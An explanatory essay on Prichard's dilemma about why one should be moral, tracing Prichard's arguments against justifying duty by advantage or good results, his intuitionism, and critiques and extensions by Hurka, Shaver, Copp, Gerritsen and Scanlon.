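# Prichard's Dilemma: Why Any Justification of Being Moral Seems to Fail

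## Prichard's argument that duty cannot be justified

Prichard's dilemma concerns how to answer the question "Why be moral?" A moral answer, such as "because it is your duty", assumes what is in doubt. A non-moral answer, such as "because it will benefit you", may give you a reason to do the act but does not explain why the act is a duty.

T. M. Scanlon, a contemporary American philosopher, gave Prichard's dilemma its name and its two-sided form, but the underlying argument comes from Harold Arthur Prichard (1871–1947), who taught philosophy at Oxford for most of his life and published very little. Jonathan Dancy, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Harold Arthur Prichard*, calls him the acknowledged leader of a group of Oxford moral philosophers between the two World Wars. In his best-known paper, *Does Moral Philosophy Rest on a Mistake?* (1912), Prichard argued that moral philosophers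 since Plato had been looking for a proof that nobody can give, because people can know their duties only directly.

Prichard thought that people demand a proof of duty because keeping promises, paying debts and telling the truth are often irksome and sometimes require sacrifice. A thoughtful person who notices this begins to wonder whether these duties are real, or whether he might as well try to have a good time. But he still feels that he ought to do these things, so he asks for an argument to show that the feeling is justified.

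Prichard compares this person to Glaucon, Plato's brother and a speaker in the *Republic*. Glaucon tells the story of the ring of Gyges, in which a shepherd finds a ring that makes its wearer invisible and uses it to seduce the queen, kill the king and take the throne. Glaucon suggests that anyone with such a ring would do much the same, so perhaps people act justly only because they fear getting caught. He does not believe this himself, but he wants Socrates to show that justice is worth having even for a man who gets no reward for it and whom everybody thinks a villain. The ring is useful here because it removes the most familiar benefits of doing one's duty, which are avoiding punishment and having a good reputation.

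According to Prichard, philosophers have given such a person two kinds of answer. Some tell him that doing his duty will make him happy. Others tell him that his duty involves something good, either a result of the act or the act itself. Prichard says all answers fall into these two kinds "from the necessities of the case", but he does not show that no other kind is possible.

### The claim that duty pays

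Prichard finds this claim in Plato, Butler, Hutcheson, Paley and Mill, and he thinks it is a natural one. People usually ask "Why should I do this?" when they do not feel like doing it, and a good reply removes their reluctance. A patient who dislikes his medicine will take it once he learns that it will cure him. The reason can also lie in the activity itself, as when someone realises that he would enjoy a game of golf.

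The same treatment does not work for a promise that has become burdensome to keep. The person wanted to know whether he ought to keep it. If he learns that keeping it will bring him something he wants, he gains a motive and stops hesitating, but he has not learned whether he was bound to keep it in the first place. Such an answer does not show that we ought to keep our promises, and Prichard writes that it "only makes us want to keep them".

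He credits Immanuel Kant with seeing this point. Kant distinguished hypothetical imperatives, which tell a person what to do if he has a certain aim ("if you want to get well, take the medicine"), from categorical imperatives, which bind him whatever his aims are. Prichard's one complaint is that Kant should not have called the hypothetical kind imperatives, because they only state that a certain means is necessary for a certain end.

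Shaver (2022) points out in *The Decline of Egoism* that this argument has a gap. Prichard begins by talking about a person's advantage or happiness and ends by talking about what the person wants, as if these were the same, but they can differ. Prichard later used the example of getting out of bed early, saying that the thought of some gain might make us less unwilling to get up but would not make us think it a duty. An egoist, who thinks a person ought to do whatever best serves his own interest, can reply that you ought to get up regardless of what you want at the moment, because you will be better off for it. This "ought" is as categorical as Kant's. So Prichard's point about wanting works only against those who rest duty on our desires. He needed another argument against those who rest it on our good, which he gave in 1928.

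### The claim that the act produces something good

The next answer has the advantage of not appealing to the agent's desires. On this view, certain things, such as happiness or knowledge, are good no matter who has them, and we ought to do the acts that produce them. Prichard calls this utilitarianism in a broad sense, since the goods can include things other than pleasure.

One might argue that I ought to pay a debt because it would be good for my creditor to live in some comfort, and my paying him would help to bring this about. Prichard objects that neither premise contains an "ought", and that an "ought" can come only from another "ought". The argument therefore needs a further premise, that what is good ought to be. He thinks this premise is false, because "ought" applies only to actions. When people complain that the world is not as it ought to be, they mean that God or some human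 being has failed to make it so. We can feel bound only to do what is in our power, and only our actions are directly in our power.

Dancy illustrates the missing step with an example. It would be good if you gave money to a hospital, and you would give some if I wrote to ask you. It follows that my writing the letter would have a good result, but not that I ought to write it.

Consequentialists, who think that the rightness of acts depends on their results, can reply by starting from an "ought". Hurka (2010), in *Underivative Duty*, notes that one can hold that we ought to promote the good and that this duty rests on nothing further. Consequentialists can then infer one "ought" from another, as Prichard requires, without having to say that states of affairs "ought to be". According to Hurka, the leading consequentialists of the day (Henry Sidgwick, Hastings Rashdall and G. E. Moore) treated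 their basic duty as needing no further ground. W. D. Ross, Prichard's Oxford colleague, was not a consequentialist but accepted a duty to promote the good as one among several.

I think this reply succeeds against the logical objection. The objection then applies only to the view that a claim about what is good already entails a claim about what we ought to do. Hurka finds this view in Moore's *Principia Ethica*, and it is much narrower than utilitarianism in general. Prichard's targets may also have used "ought to be" more loosely than he assumed. The notes to Shaver's earlier *Prichard's Arguments against Ideal Utilitarianism* (2017) quote John Laird, one of those targets, as saying that "ought" implies agency.

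Prichard thought the better test was to compare the theory with what we actually believe. If we ask ourselves whether we ought to pay our debts *because* this will make the creditor more comfortable, or to tell the truth *because* the hearer will end up with a true belief, he expects us to answer "No" immediately. A debtor ought to pay because he borrowed the money. Cases of justice between two people make the point more clearly, since the unjust act may have better results on balance.

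Prichard concedes that if we did not think pain bad, we might not think it wrong to inflict it. But he denies that the badness of pain is why inflicting it is wrong. In a footnote, he argues that if it were, it would be equally a reason not to inflict pain on ourselves. Yet we call someone who hurts himself for no reason foolish, and do not say that he has acted wrongly.

This example proves less than Prichard wanted. To call the man foolish is surely to admit that he had some reason not to hurt himself, and the pain looks like that reason. Prichard also allows elsewhere in the paper that people have duties concerning themselves, such as a duty to overcome their own timidity. A milder conclusion fits the example better, and Shaver suggests that Prichard may have held it: the badness of the pain is not the *whole* reason, because it also matters how the agent stands to the person who suffers.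 (Dancy reads Prichard as going further and denying that goodness or badness is ever part of what makes an act right. Hurka thinks the 1912 text does not support this.)

The example of the debt is stronger, though it will not persuade a consequentialist who already thinks our convictions about debts need correcting. Shaver observes that such arguments have been quite influential but have not put an end to utilitarianism.

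### The claim that the act is good in itself

If the results of keeping a promise do not explain why we ought to keep it, perhaps the goodness of the act itself does. Prichard thought this the most appealing of the three answers, because the goodness of an act seems more closely connected to the duty to do it than the goodness of its results does.

His reply depends on the claim that when we call an act good in itself, we are always judging its motive. He thinks an act is good in this sense only if the agent did it because he thought he ought to, or from a desire that springs from some good emotion, such as gratitude, affection or public spirit.

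Suppose a woman repays a loan because she thinks she ought to, and we admire her for it. In admiring her, we already assume that repaying it was right, so we cannot use the goodness of her act to establish that it was right without arguing in a circle.

Suppose a man visits a friend in hospital only because he is fond of him. The visit is good, and no circularity arises, but his fondness does not show that he *owes* his friend a visit. Prichard says that we cannot feel we ought to do something when, by hypothesis, only the desire to do it prompts us. As a claim about people, this is too strong, since someone can want to do a thing and also know that they must. Prichard himself later describes, for example, a doctor who looks after patients both from interest in them and from a sense of duty. But he needs only the weaker claim that the goodness of the desire does not create the duty, and that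 seems right.

Both halves of the argument rest on a distinction between the right and the good. An act's rightness does not depend on its motive, whereas what Prichard calls its intrinsic goodness comes from its motive. When I ask whether I ought to pay my bills, I am asking whether I ought to make sure the tradesmen get what I promised them. If I pay only out of fear of the county court, I have still done what I ought, though I have not done it *as* I ought.

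Prichard also argues that no one can have a duty to act from a particular motive. To feel that I ought to pay is already to be moved towards paying, so a duty to pay from a sense of duty would require me to be moved towards being moved, which he thinks impossible. Dancy gives a plainer reason on Prichard's behalf, that we cannot choose our motives when we act and can at most train ourselves to have better ones next time.

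The weak point in Prichard's argument is the premise that only motives make acts good. Someone might think that fair dealing is valuable in itself, regardless of who does it or why, and Prichard says little in reply except that the matter is unquestionable.

"Dilemma" is Prichard's own word for this argument about motives, and only the half about the sense of duty involves circularity. His other objections are that some justifications offer a motive in place of a duty, some lack a premise, and some appeal to a good desire from which no duty follows. The later version, in which every moral answer is trivial and every non-moral answer is irrelevant, is simpler than anything in the 1912 paper.

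### The argument of *Duty and Interest*

Prichard returned to the claim that doing one's duty is to one's advantage in *Duty and Interest*, his inaugural lecture as White's Professor of Moral Philosophy, delivered on 29 October 1928. His argument there, unlike his earlier one, does not depend on conflating advantage with desire.

Prichard's argument starts from the premise that whatever makes an act a duty also settles what the duty is. If I ought to repay you because I borrowed from you, my duty is to repay what I borrow. But if I ought to repay you because it will be to my advantage, my duty is really to seek my advantage, and repaying you is just one way of doing so. The same would be true of my duties to tell the truth and to look after my parents. I would then have a single duty, and Prichard remarks that "no one actually thinks it". We believe that we ought to keep promises because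 they are promises, so a philosopher who defends our ordinary convictions by appeal to advantage implies that they are all mistaken.

Suppose a stranger has fallen in the street and is in agony, and a passer-by has something in his bag that would help her. Suppose also that helping her would make his own life go better. Her pain would stop and he would gain, and both facts count in favour of helping. If his gain is what makes helping his duty, then his duty is really to improve his own life, and her pain only gives him an opportunity to do so. He could walk past her with a clear conscience if he had an equally good way of benefiting himself elsewhere. I doubt that many people can believe this once it is spelled out.

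Prichard's argument is strong because it does not require him to deny that just people are happier. Even if Socrates proved to Glaucon that the shepherd's crimes made him wretched, with or without the ring, it would still be odd to say that this was why the shepherd ought not to have killed the king.

The argument can also do without the premise most open to dispute, that the ground of a duty fixes its content. Hurka points out that this leaves a more modest objection, that the appeal to advantage leaves our duties in place but explains them wrongly. That is enough for Prichard's purpose. It also matches his complaint about debts and good results, where he allowed that a theory might pick out the right acts but objected to its account of why they are right.

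An egoist can reply that she is talking about what people have reason to do, all things considered, not about "duty" in Prichard's sense, and that Prichard often writes as if self-interest gave no reason for anything. Shaver accepts this criticism of Prichard, since if I pull someone out of a river to collect a reward, the reward is a reason for doing it. But he thinks Prichard's objection still holds when the subject is reasons rather than duty. The fact that an act would help another person seems to be a reason to do it, in the egoist's own sense, whether or not the helper benefits. Shaver finds the best statement of this in A. C. Ewing, a Cambridge philosopher of the next generation, who wrote that even if hurting others never increased my own pleasure, this would plainly not be the main reason why it is wrong.

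All of this rests on an intuition that someone could reject. Hurka responds that the egoist's own principle also rests on an intuition, and a less attractive one.

One can also accept the argument without accepting Prichard's larger conclusion. The historian of ethics T. H. Irwin objects that a reflective person may properly ask, in a calm moment, what the point of morality is. Shaver agrees that this question is legitimate. He thinks Prichard was right to reject the egoist's answer, but that rejecting it does not show the question itself to be mistaken.

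### Did Prichard misread Plato, Aristotle and Butler?

Prichard aimed these arguments at some of the most admired writers on ethics, and many readers have thought that he misread them. According to Brown (2012), he believed that both ancient and more recent ethics commonly presupposed that an act cannot be right unless it is to the agent's advantage, and *Duty and Interest* singles out this presupposition. His main example was Plato. In the *Republic*, Socrates has to answer the claim that justice is "another's good", and Prichard inferred that Socrates could refute it only by showing that justice is one's own good, meaning one's own advantage. Reviewers of the lecture disputed this reading of Plato, but Shaver notes that they did not dispute the claim that showing duty to be advantageous is beside the point.

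In 1912 Prichard wrote that a close reading of Aristotle's *Ethics* produces an "extreme sense of dissatisfaction." J. O. Urmson, who introduced a later edition of Prichard's papers, thought the remark imperceptive, but Hurka defends Prichard. The dissatisfaction comes from wanting Aristotle to prove that we ought to do our duty, and Prichard adds that he does not blame Aristotle for failing to do what cannot be done.

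Prichard's later essay on the meaning of *agathon*, the Greek word for "good", is harder to defend. He argued that when Aristotle calls something good, he means that it contributes to the agent's pleasure. Most scholars think J. L. Austin refuted this. Prichard also took Joseph Butler for a psychological egoist, someone who thinks people only ever desire their own good, though Butler is famous for arguing the opposite. Hurka calls the weaker of these readings ridiculous and traces them to Prichard's habit of assuming that anyone who rejected his view must hold one very implausible alternative.

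Still, he thinks the objection survives a fairer reading of Aristotle. On the standard interpretation, Aristotle means by "good" whatever contributes to a person's *eudaimonia*, or living well, and acting virtuously is part of living well. This view doesn't recommend virtue for its pleasures. But on this view, the passer-by should relieve the stranger's pain because doing so, from the right motives, is part of a good life for the passer-by. The explanation still rests on the helper's own good, when it ought to rest on the stranger's pain.

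Hurka illustrates the oddity with a passage in which Aristotle says that letting a friend do a fine deed may be nobler than doing it oneself. If two such friends come across a drowning man, each should want the other to rescue him, so as to keep the larger share of nobility, and they could keep deferring to each other instead of saving him.

Aristotle's defenders reply that he does not treat virtue as a means to some further benefit, and that helping another person for her own sake is itself part of living well. Shaver is not persuaded, because Aristotle still seems to recommend virtue as a benefit to the person who has it. He mentions a possible way out, which he credits to Joyce Jenkins. The virtuous person may have two independent reasons to act, the other person's good and his own, which always favor the same action. If Aristotle thought that, Prichard's objection does not apply to him,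 because the stranger's pain would count in its own right. Shaver calls the question thorny and leaves it open, and I don't think the evidence he and Hurka give settles it.

Hurka extends the objection beyond the Greeks to R. M. Hare's argument for utilitarianism, John Rawls's theory of justice and Christine Korsgaard's appeal to a person's "practical identity". He says each begins with an agent whose basic concern is with himself. He admits that he does not argue for this, and the claim about Rawls in particular needs an argument. Rawls imagines people choosing principles of justice without knowing who they will be in the resulting society. They look after their own interests, but because of their ignorance they must consider everyone's position. It is far from clear that Rawls intends their self-concern to explain why injustice is wrong.

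## The intuitionist answer: duties are known without proof

Prichard concluded from the failure of every attempt to justify our duties that we already know many of them, whereas a sceptic might conclude that we have none. He thought people ask for a proof only because they have forgotten how they know their duties. His view is a form of intuitionism, which holds that people know some moral truths directly, without inferring them from anything else.

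### How a person comes to see a duty

In *Does Moral Philosophy Rest on a Mistake?*, Prichard says an act is right because it brings about something of a certain kind, A, and the agent stands in a certain relation, B, to other people or to himself. Suppose a neighbour once helped you and you are wondering whether to do something for him. Here A is a service to the neighbour, and B is your being someone he has helped.

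You may have to think before you can see that you owe your neighbour anything. You may have forgotten that he once did you a kindness. People can also fail to foresee what an act will do, as when someone about to tell a funny story does not realise that it will hurt a listener. Memory and foresight correct these mistakes, and neither is a specifically moral kind of thinking. Once you have the facts straight, you need no further argument to recognise that you ought to do the neighbour a service because he did you one. Prichard compares this to recognising that a three-sided figure must have three angles. He calls both truths self-evident, meaning that a person can know them just by understanding them, though they need not be obvious to someone who has not yet understood the case.

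Prichard's view explains why a duty so often seems to need a reason. If a friend tells you that you ought to give your neighbour a present, you can fairly ask why, since people have no general duty to give their neighbours presents. Your friend reminds you that the neighbour once helped you. Prichard thinks this only completes the description of the act and doesn't prove the duty. You ought to repay your neighbour, and the present is a way of doing so. If you then ask why you should repay someone who has helped you, your friend has nothing to add. According to Prichard, philosophers saw that "Why give him a present?" has an answer and wrongly assumed that "Why repay him?" must have one too.

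The relations that create duties vary widely. You owe a debt because of something you did, and gratitude because of something another person did. You owe people the truth because they trust you to tell it. You ought not to hurt a stranger's feelings simply because you are both human beings living in the same world. The duty to overcome your own timidity rests on your relation to your own character, which only you can directly change.

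Prichard expected readers to object that this leaves our duties unconnected. He replies that the qualities we think good, such as courage, humility and an interest in knowledge, are just as unconnected. He also argues, as he later did against egoists, that if all our duties had a single basis, we would have only one duty, though a utilitarian would readily accept that.

We learn our duties from particular cases, but what we learn is general. If the neighbour's kindness makes it right to repay him, a similar kindness from anyone else would also count in favour of repaying them. Hurka therefore rejects the common view that Prichard was a particularist, someone who denies that there are true moral principles.

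### Doubting a duty and doubting a sum

Prichard modelled this account on his view of knowledge in general. René Descartes saw how often people make mistakes and looked for a test that would show which of his thoughts were knowledge. The test he chose was whether he conceived a thing clearly and distinctly. Prichard argues that no such test can help. If you cannot know that 7 × 4 = 28 until you have established that your state of mind is knowledge, then you cannot know that your state of mind is knowledge until you have established that this second thought is knowledge too, and so on without end.

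You can still have a real doubt about the sum. You may remember getting 28 yesterday but not how, and wonder whether you got it right. The remedy is to do the sum again.

Prichard recommends the same remedy for moral doubt. If a man who has borrowed money from a friend begins to wonder, after reading some philosophy, whether anyone has to repay debts, he should put himself back in the situation of owing the money, or imagine it vividly, "letting our capacities of moral thinking do their work". Dancy, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, adds that thinking about the principle that people should pay their debts will not restore the man's confidence in it, since people discover such principles by reflecting on particular cases.

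The comparison with arithmetic makes moral intuition look more reliable than it is. Almost everyone who works out 7 × 4 again gets 28, and anyone who doubts it can count seven rows of four coins. A man who imagines his debt again may just be repeating what he was brought up to believe. Schmidtz (2007), in *Because It's Right*, argues that an intuitionist has to give some account of why we are entitled to trust an intuition, and that in doing so he begins to abandon Prichard's position. You might sensibly refuse to get into someone's car on a hunch, but if so, you have learned from experience to trust hunches of that sort.

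An intuitionist can answer with Prichard's own regress argument. We also have to know whatever experience teaches us about our intuitions, so at some point we must know something without first showing that our way of knowing it is reliable. This seems right, but it shows only that we know some things directly, not that our duties are among them.

### Disagreement and conflicting duties

Prichard holds that duties are self-evident, so he needs to explain why people disagree about them. He replies in a footnote that only a morally developed person can appreciate a duty, and that people develop to different degrees. He thinks people usually fail to recognize a duty because they have not thought enough about the facts. Someone who denies owing his neighbour anything, for example, may never have considered what the neighbour did for him. Prichard adds that even the best people miss many of their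 duties, which in the end cover almost the whole of life.

This explains a lot of everyday disagreement. It is less convincing when two thoughtful people know all the same facts and still disagree, for example about whether to keep a promise to a dead friend when breaking it would help someone living. Prichard has to say that at least one of them is morally less developed, and he gives us no way of telling which, apart from the intuitions they disagree about. His best defence is that other theories face much the same problem, since a utilitarian and a Kantian who have run out of arguments can also appeal only to their convictions.

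The same footnote deals with conflicts of duty. If you have promised to meet a student and your father is taken ill, you seem to have two self-evident duties and can fulfil only one. Prichard says that duties come in degrees, and that you should ask which duty is greater, not which act would do more good. Ross developed this idea into his theory of prima facie duties. In his theory, a fact such as your having made a promise counts towards an act being your duty, and you have to judge in each case which of these facts matters most.

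### The man who would gain by killing his cousin

Re-imagining the situation may help someone whose confidence has slipped, but a determined sceptic can appeal to the instrumental principle that a person has reason to do only what serves his own desires. Keeping a promise sometimes serves none of them, so the sceptic concludes that we sometimes have no reason to keep a promise.

Hurka reconstructs Prichard's reply along the lines of G. E. Moore's answer to skeptics about the external world. Moore said we are surer of the objects around us than of any theory of knowledge that casts doubt on them. Similarly, Prichard can say we are surer of our duties than of the instrumental principle.

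Hurka imagines a man who wants above all to be rich and knows that the most effective way is to kill his cousin and inherit her money. The instrumental principle implies that he ought to kill her. Most people are far more confident that he ought not to than they are of any general claim about reasons and desires, so they should give up the principle.

The principle is appealing partly because it resembles harmless claims. One is that killing his cousin would make the man rich, which is a fact about means and ends. Another is that he ought either to take the means to his goal or to give up the goal, a requirement he can meet by caring less about money. The sceptic needs the much stronger claim that the man ought simply to kill her, which hardly anyone finds attractive when it is stated on its own.

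Murder is the easiest case for Prichard. People are less sure that they must keep a tiresome promise when nobody would mind much if they broke it, and the murder example does not show that they must. But the instrumental principle is supposed to cover every reason anyone has, so one convincing counterexample refutes it. The sceptic would then need a different argument against the duty to keep promises.

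### Is there only one "ought"?

The sceptic might say that he was asking whether it is *rational* to do what morality requires, and that he never denied that killing the cousin is *morally* wrong. Prichard answers that this question cannot even be framed, because the only genuine "ought" is the moral one. The "ought" in Kant's hypothetical imperatives does not count, since it only states a means to an end. So to ask why we ought to do what we morally ought to do is to ask why we ought to do what we ought to do. In a later manuscript, which Gerritsen (2022) quotes in *Demystifying Normativity*, Prichard says that the question "not only looks but is ridiculous".

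Hurka accepts the single "ought", but he points out that it settles very little by itself. A follower of Thomas Hobbes could keep the same view without mentioning rationality, by saying that our one *moral* duty is to satisfy our own desires. The single "ought" does, however, take away an unfair advantage from the sceptic. He can no longer assume that self-interest comes first because it is "rational", and has to defend his principle against examples like the cousin.

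Other philosophers think that there are several independent "oughts" (moral, prudential, aesthetic and so on) and that we must weigh them against each other. Hurka tests this idea by imagining a woman who can produce either 9 units of pleasure for herself or 10 for other people. Many would say that she may choose her own 9, but that she must choose the others' pleasure if she could produce 1,000 units for them. The prudential "ought" seems to outweigh the moral one in the first case and to be outweighed by it in the second.

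Prichard and Ross would have denied that she may choose her own 9, because they believed that we have a duty to promote other people's pleasure but no duty to promote our own. Ewing, and later Michael Stocker, pointed out that if she has no duty to promote her own pleasure, she must choose 9 units for others even over 1,000 for herself, which is absurd.

Hurka's repair adds a moral *permission* to pursue one's own pleasure, which can outweigh a duty. It does so when a person must choose between 9 units of pleasure for herself and 10 for others, but not when the others would get 1,000. It also lets her take 1,000 for herself when the others would get only 9. Because she doesn't have to use the permission, she does nothing wrong if she gives up 10 units so that others can have 9, which a prudential duty would not explain so easily.

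The repair works, but it does not show that the permission belongs to morality. Gerritsen has a good objection to Hurka's claim that it matters little whether we call the common "ought" moral. The rules of etiquette also apply to people regardless of what they want, so an "ought" can be categorical without being moral. If it turned out that only requirements of rationality really bind us, renaming those requirements "moral" would not show that people must keep their promises. An intuitionist should therefore not rely much on the name. He can say that the man ought not to kill his cousin in whatever sense of "ought" settles what to do.

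A different worry is that duty is more specific than "ought". Darwall (2025), in *Normativity in Contemporary (and the History of) Ethics*, observes that two people can agree that the best moral reasons favor giving a kidney to a stranger, yet disagree about whether anyone is *obliged* to do it. Darwall thinks that an act is obligatory only if failing to do it, without an excuse, would deserve blame. On this account, "Do I have sufficient reason to do my duty?" is a real question, but the answer is always yes, because it makes no sense to blame someone while accepting that he had sufficient reason for what he did. Prichard would then be wrong to call the question empty, but right that someone who accepts a duty cannot consistently doubt that he has sufficient reason to do it.

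### What Aurelia is asking

Copp (2010), in *The Wrong Answer to an Improper Question?*, argues that Prichard ran two questions together. He imagines Aurelia standing on a crowded bus next to an old man whose wallet is almost falling out of his pocket. She could warn him, or she could steal the wallet without getting caught. When she says "Why shouldn't I take it?", she may want evidence that morality really forbids this, which Copp calls the "Is it required?" question. Or she may be certain that stealing it is wrong and wonder why that should matter to her, which is the "Why be moral?" question. She could ask this second question without being tempted to steal, for example if she has decided to warn the man and just wants to understand what gives moral reasons their force.

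If duties are self-evident, Aurelia needs no proof that morality forbids the theft. Copp argues that this does not answer "Why be moral?" Black and Tiffany (2007) defend Prichard in *Moral Philosophy Does Not Rest on a Mistake*. They say that although his 1912 paper is often ambiguous, his later writings are mainly about whether we have reason to do our duty. Prichard's remark about the "ridiculous" question supports their reading.

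An intuitionist can also say that if Aurelia sees that she ought to leave the wallet alone, she sees a reason to leave it alone. Copp is prepared to grant this, but thinks she can still ask for a *further* reason, or ask whether moral reasons have any real force. Asking for a further reason leads back to the justifications that Prichard rejected, but the question about force is harder to dismiss.

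Copp also objects that a self-evident truth may have a proof, even if nobody needs the proof to know it. Prichard's own example, 7 × 4 = 28, can be proved from the definitions of the numbers and of multiplication. So looking for a proof of our duties is not a mistake just because they are self-evident. To show that it is a mistake, Prichard has to rely on his objections to particular justifications, which cannot rule out one that nobody has thought of yet. He can still claim that we know our duties whether or not anyone proves them, but this is a much weaker claim than the title of his paper suggests.

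According to Schmidtz, W. D. Falk accused Prichard of equivocating between "internalist" and "externalist" senses of "ought". In the internalist sense, a person who accepts that she ought to do something is already moved to do it, at least a little. In the externalist sense, she can accept it without having any motive to do it. Aurelia can sensibly ask what would move her to do what she ought if she uses the word in the externalist sense, but hardly if she uses it in the internalist sense.

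In 1912 Prichard treated the sense of duty as a motive in its own right. By 1928, as Dancy explains, he thought that nobody acts without some desire, so a sense of duty moves people only if they also want to do what is right. An intuitionist can avoid the equivocation by keeping to the later view. If Aurelia has no desire to do right, that is a fact about her motives, and she may still have a duty and a reason. But on this view moral knowledge has no built-in connection with action, a point that critics of intuitionism emphasized.

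### Whether some "oughts" have more authority than others

Aurelia's question about the force of moral reasons is now a subject of its own, called authoritative normativity. McPherson and Plunkett (2024), in *Authoritative Normativity*, introduce it with a seven-year-old, Lyra, who has made a rule that everyone in her treehouse must wear a hat. You put your head in, hatless, to say that dinner is ready. You have broken the rule, whether or not you care about it, but nobody would think that you really ought to have worn a hat. Lyra's rule is normative only in the "generic" sense that people can follow or break it, whereas an authoritative norm concerns what we really ought to do.

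Gerritsen uses this distinction to restate "Why be moral?" as the question of whether moral requirements have authority or are more like Lyra's rule. She denies that the answer is self-evident. A man who admits that avoiding tax is wrong but does it anyway may be describing a moral norm without granting it authority, and the meaning of his words doesn't rule this out. Even if authority were part of the meaning of "duty", a sceptic could ask whether we have any duties in that sense.

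This is a strong argument against anyone who tries to answer the sceptic by definition, as Prichard did when he wrote in the manuscript that "right" is only a synonym for "ought to be done". But it does not address his main view, that we know by intuition that morality has authority. Gerritsen sets this possibility aside because she thinks such theories have well-known problems. Prichard would say that Aurelia, looking at the old man, can see that she really ought not to take his wallet, and not only that a rule forbids it.

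Some philosophers doubt that talk of authority means anything. McPherson and Plunkett describe Derek Baker's argument that people who try to explain authority either rely on metaphors, such as normative "oomph", or give the circular explanation that the authoritative "ought" is the one we ought to follow. If Baker is right, an intuitionist cannot claim that morality has authority, nor can a sceptic complain that morality lacks it.

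One response is to treat authority as a basic idea that we understand but cannot define. We can tell the difference between robbing an old man and forgetting a hat, even if we cannot say what the difference is. This would have suited Prichard, who thought that any explanation of duty in other terms turns it into something else. It is less satisfying for Aurelia if she has already decided to warn the man, because she had no doubt about what to do and wanted to understand why it matters.

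## Scanlon's version and the search for a reason between the two horns

In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), Scanlon tries to answer the question that Aurelia still has: if an act is wrong, why is that a reason not to do it? *How to Solve Prichard's Dilemma* (Rieder 2015) explains that Scanlon thinks this involves two questions: what people care about when they care about right and wrong, and why they must care about it. A good answer therefore has to be both relevant to morality and explanatory.

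If a woman asks why she should give money to famine relief, we could answer "because it is your duty". We would expect a good person to give for that reason, but she cannot see its point without already thinking about morality. She could see the point of "because it will make you happy" without thinking about morality, but we would not expect a good person to give for that reason. Scanlon calls it an "implausibly external incentive". Scanlon (2025), in *Morality and Responsibility*, compares such appeals to personal gain to a bribe.

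Scanlon finds a better kind of answer in Plato's *Gorgias*, where Socrates says that only a person with a disordered soul acts unjustly, and that nothing in life matters more than a healthy soul. Scanlon does not find this very convincing, but he thinks it has the right form, because a healthy soul is worth having for reasons that neither repeat the demands of morality nor look like a bribe. Prichard would have objected that the health of my soul is still my own good. Scanlon's dilemma leaves room for answers that Prichard's argument rules out.

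Scanlon's version leaves room for an answer between the two horns because an answer can be more or less relevant and can explain more or less. Scanlon arranges the possible answers on a scale from those with the most obvious moral content to those with the least. Rieder adds that happiness, though a flawed answer, is at least closer to morality than the exercise smiling gives our facial muscles. So the best answer may lie in the middle. Prokofyev (2020), in *The Justification of Morality and Prichard's Dilemma*, observes that Scanlon has turned an argument against every justification of morality into a way of choosing between them.

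Scanlon is writing for people like Aurelia once she has decided to warn the old man and wants to understand why it matters, not for someone who is indifferent to morality. He points out that Socrates' opponents in the *Gorgias* never seem really persuaded, but he does not count this as a failure because he thinks people do philosophy mainly to make up their own minds.

Gerritsen thinks the dilemma does not arise, because the appeal to duty need not be trivial. Someone who says that we have a moral reason to be moral may be making the substantial claim that moral reasons have an authority that Lyra's rule about hats lacks.

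She is right that this claim is informative, but it does not explain anything. If a reliable friend told you that you really ought to wear a hat in Lyra's treehouse, you would learn something, but you would still want to know why. Scanlon is trying to answer the same question about morality.

### Principles that no one could reasonably reject

Scanlon's answer depends on his contractualist account of what makes an act wrong. Contractualism is the view that morality consists of principles people could agree to live by. He holds that an act is wrong if it violates any set of principles for regulating behaviour that no one could reasonably reject. He assumes that the people judging the principles all want to find ones that everyone else with the same aim could accept. The account covers only what we owe to one another, so it leaves out other things many people regard as moral faults, such as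 failing to develop one's talents.

*Of Metaethics and Motivation*, by Hieronymi, illustrates the test with an example. It would be wrong for you to stomp on my foot for fun. The pain clearly helps explain why, but it cannot be the full explanation, because my dentist also causes me pain and does nothing wrong. On Scanlon's view, the pain gives me a good reason to reject any principle that would let people stomp on others' feet for fun. A principle forbidding it would deprive you of a little amusement, but you could not reasonably reject the principle for that reason if you were looking for terms that everyone could accept.

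The test also takes account of what life would be like if people generally accepted a principle. Scanlon gives the example of privacy. I need to be able to count on people not listening to my phone calls, even if nobody happens to be listening now, and I can do so only if people generally accept a principle against it.

When people live together on terms that none of them could reasonably reject, they have a relationship Scanlon calls mutual recognition. It is much less personal than friendship, but he thinks it is worth having for its own sake. Someone who does wrong damages this relationship, and Scanlon believes this is why we have reason not to do wrong. He also thinks this damage explains why wrongdoers feel estranged from others.

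Rieder points out that acting rightly is part of this relationship, not a means of getting it. Similarly, keeping a friend's secret is part of being a good friend. Scanlon's answer therefore does not seem to offer a separate reward for acting rightly. It also seems to explain something, because most people can see the attraction of being on good terms with others.

### Hieronymi's defence

Hieronymi thinks philosophers have underrated this answer, and she defends it by comparing morality with other kinds of demand. Flossing matters because it helps you avoid gum disease, and prudent advice in general matters because your well-being matters. The rules of grammar matter because communicating matters. When she asks why morality matters, she finds a wide variety of answers, most of which seem to leave something out.

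When Scanlon read Peter Singer's article arguing that people in rich countries must do far more to relieve famine, he was struck by how much good he could do. He also had what seemed a separate thought, that it would be *wrong* not to help when he could do so at little cost. A utilitarian can easily explain the first thought but not, Scanlon believes, the second. On Hieronymi's account, the second thought is about other people's standing. If I wrong you, I neglect your interests and also deny that you have as much say as I do in the terms on which we both live.

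This gives Hieronymi an advantage over Prichard, who thought there was nothing more to say about why we should do our duty. Philosophers such as Philippa Foot and Bernard Williams have suspected that the special importance we attach to morality is just a leftover from our upbringing. Prichard can only respond to this suspicion by repeating that we see our duties directly, but Hieronymi can say what is important about them.

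The main difficulty is that Scanlon's account may get the order of explanation backwards. Judith Jarvis Thomson, an American moral philosopher, could not believe that what makes torturing babies wrong is that nobody could reasonably reject principles that forbid it. She thought that people would agree to forbid it because it is so plainly wrong. Scanlon replies that the baby's suffering makes the torture wrong, since it makes it reasonable to reject any principle allowing it. He offers his formula as an account of what wrongness *is*.

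Hieronymi adds that the wrongness of an act need not be the most important reason against it, and she draws a comparison with etiquette. Perhaps the only reason to avoid bad manners as such is that they upset people's expectations, which is not very serious. But failing to thank someone may also be ungrateful, and that can matter a great deal. Similarly, a person who refrained from torturing a baby mainly because torture violates principles that no one could reasonably reject would be monstrous, because the baby's suffering should have been reason enough.

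This reply protects Scanlon from Prichard's complaint about the passer-by, because the stranger's pain remains the passer-by's main reason to help her. But it also implies that mutual recognition is a small part of why we should not do the very worst acts. Scanlon wanted to explain why morality is so important, and his explanation seems to work better for broken promises and unfair dealing than for torture.

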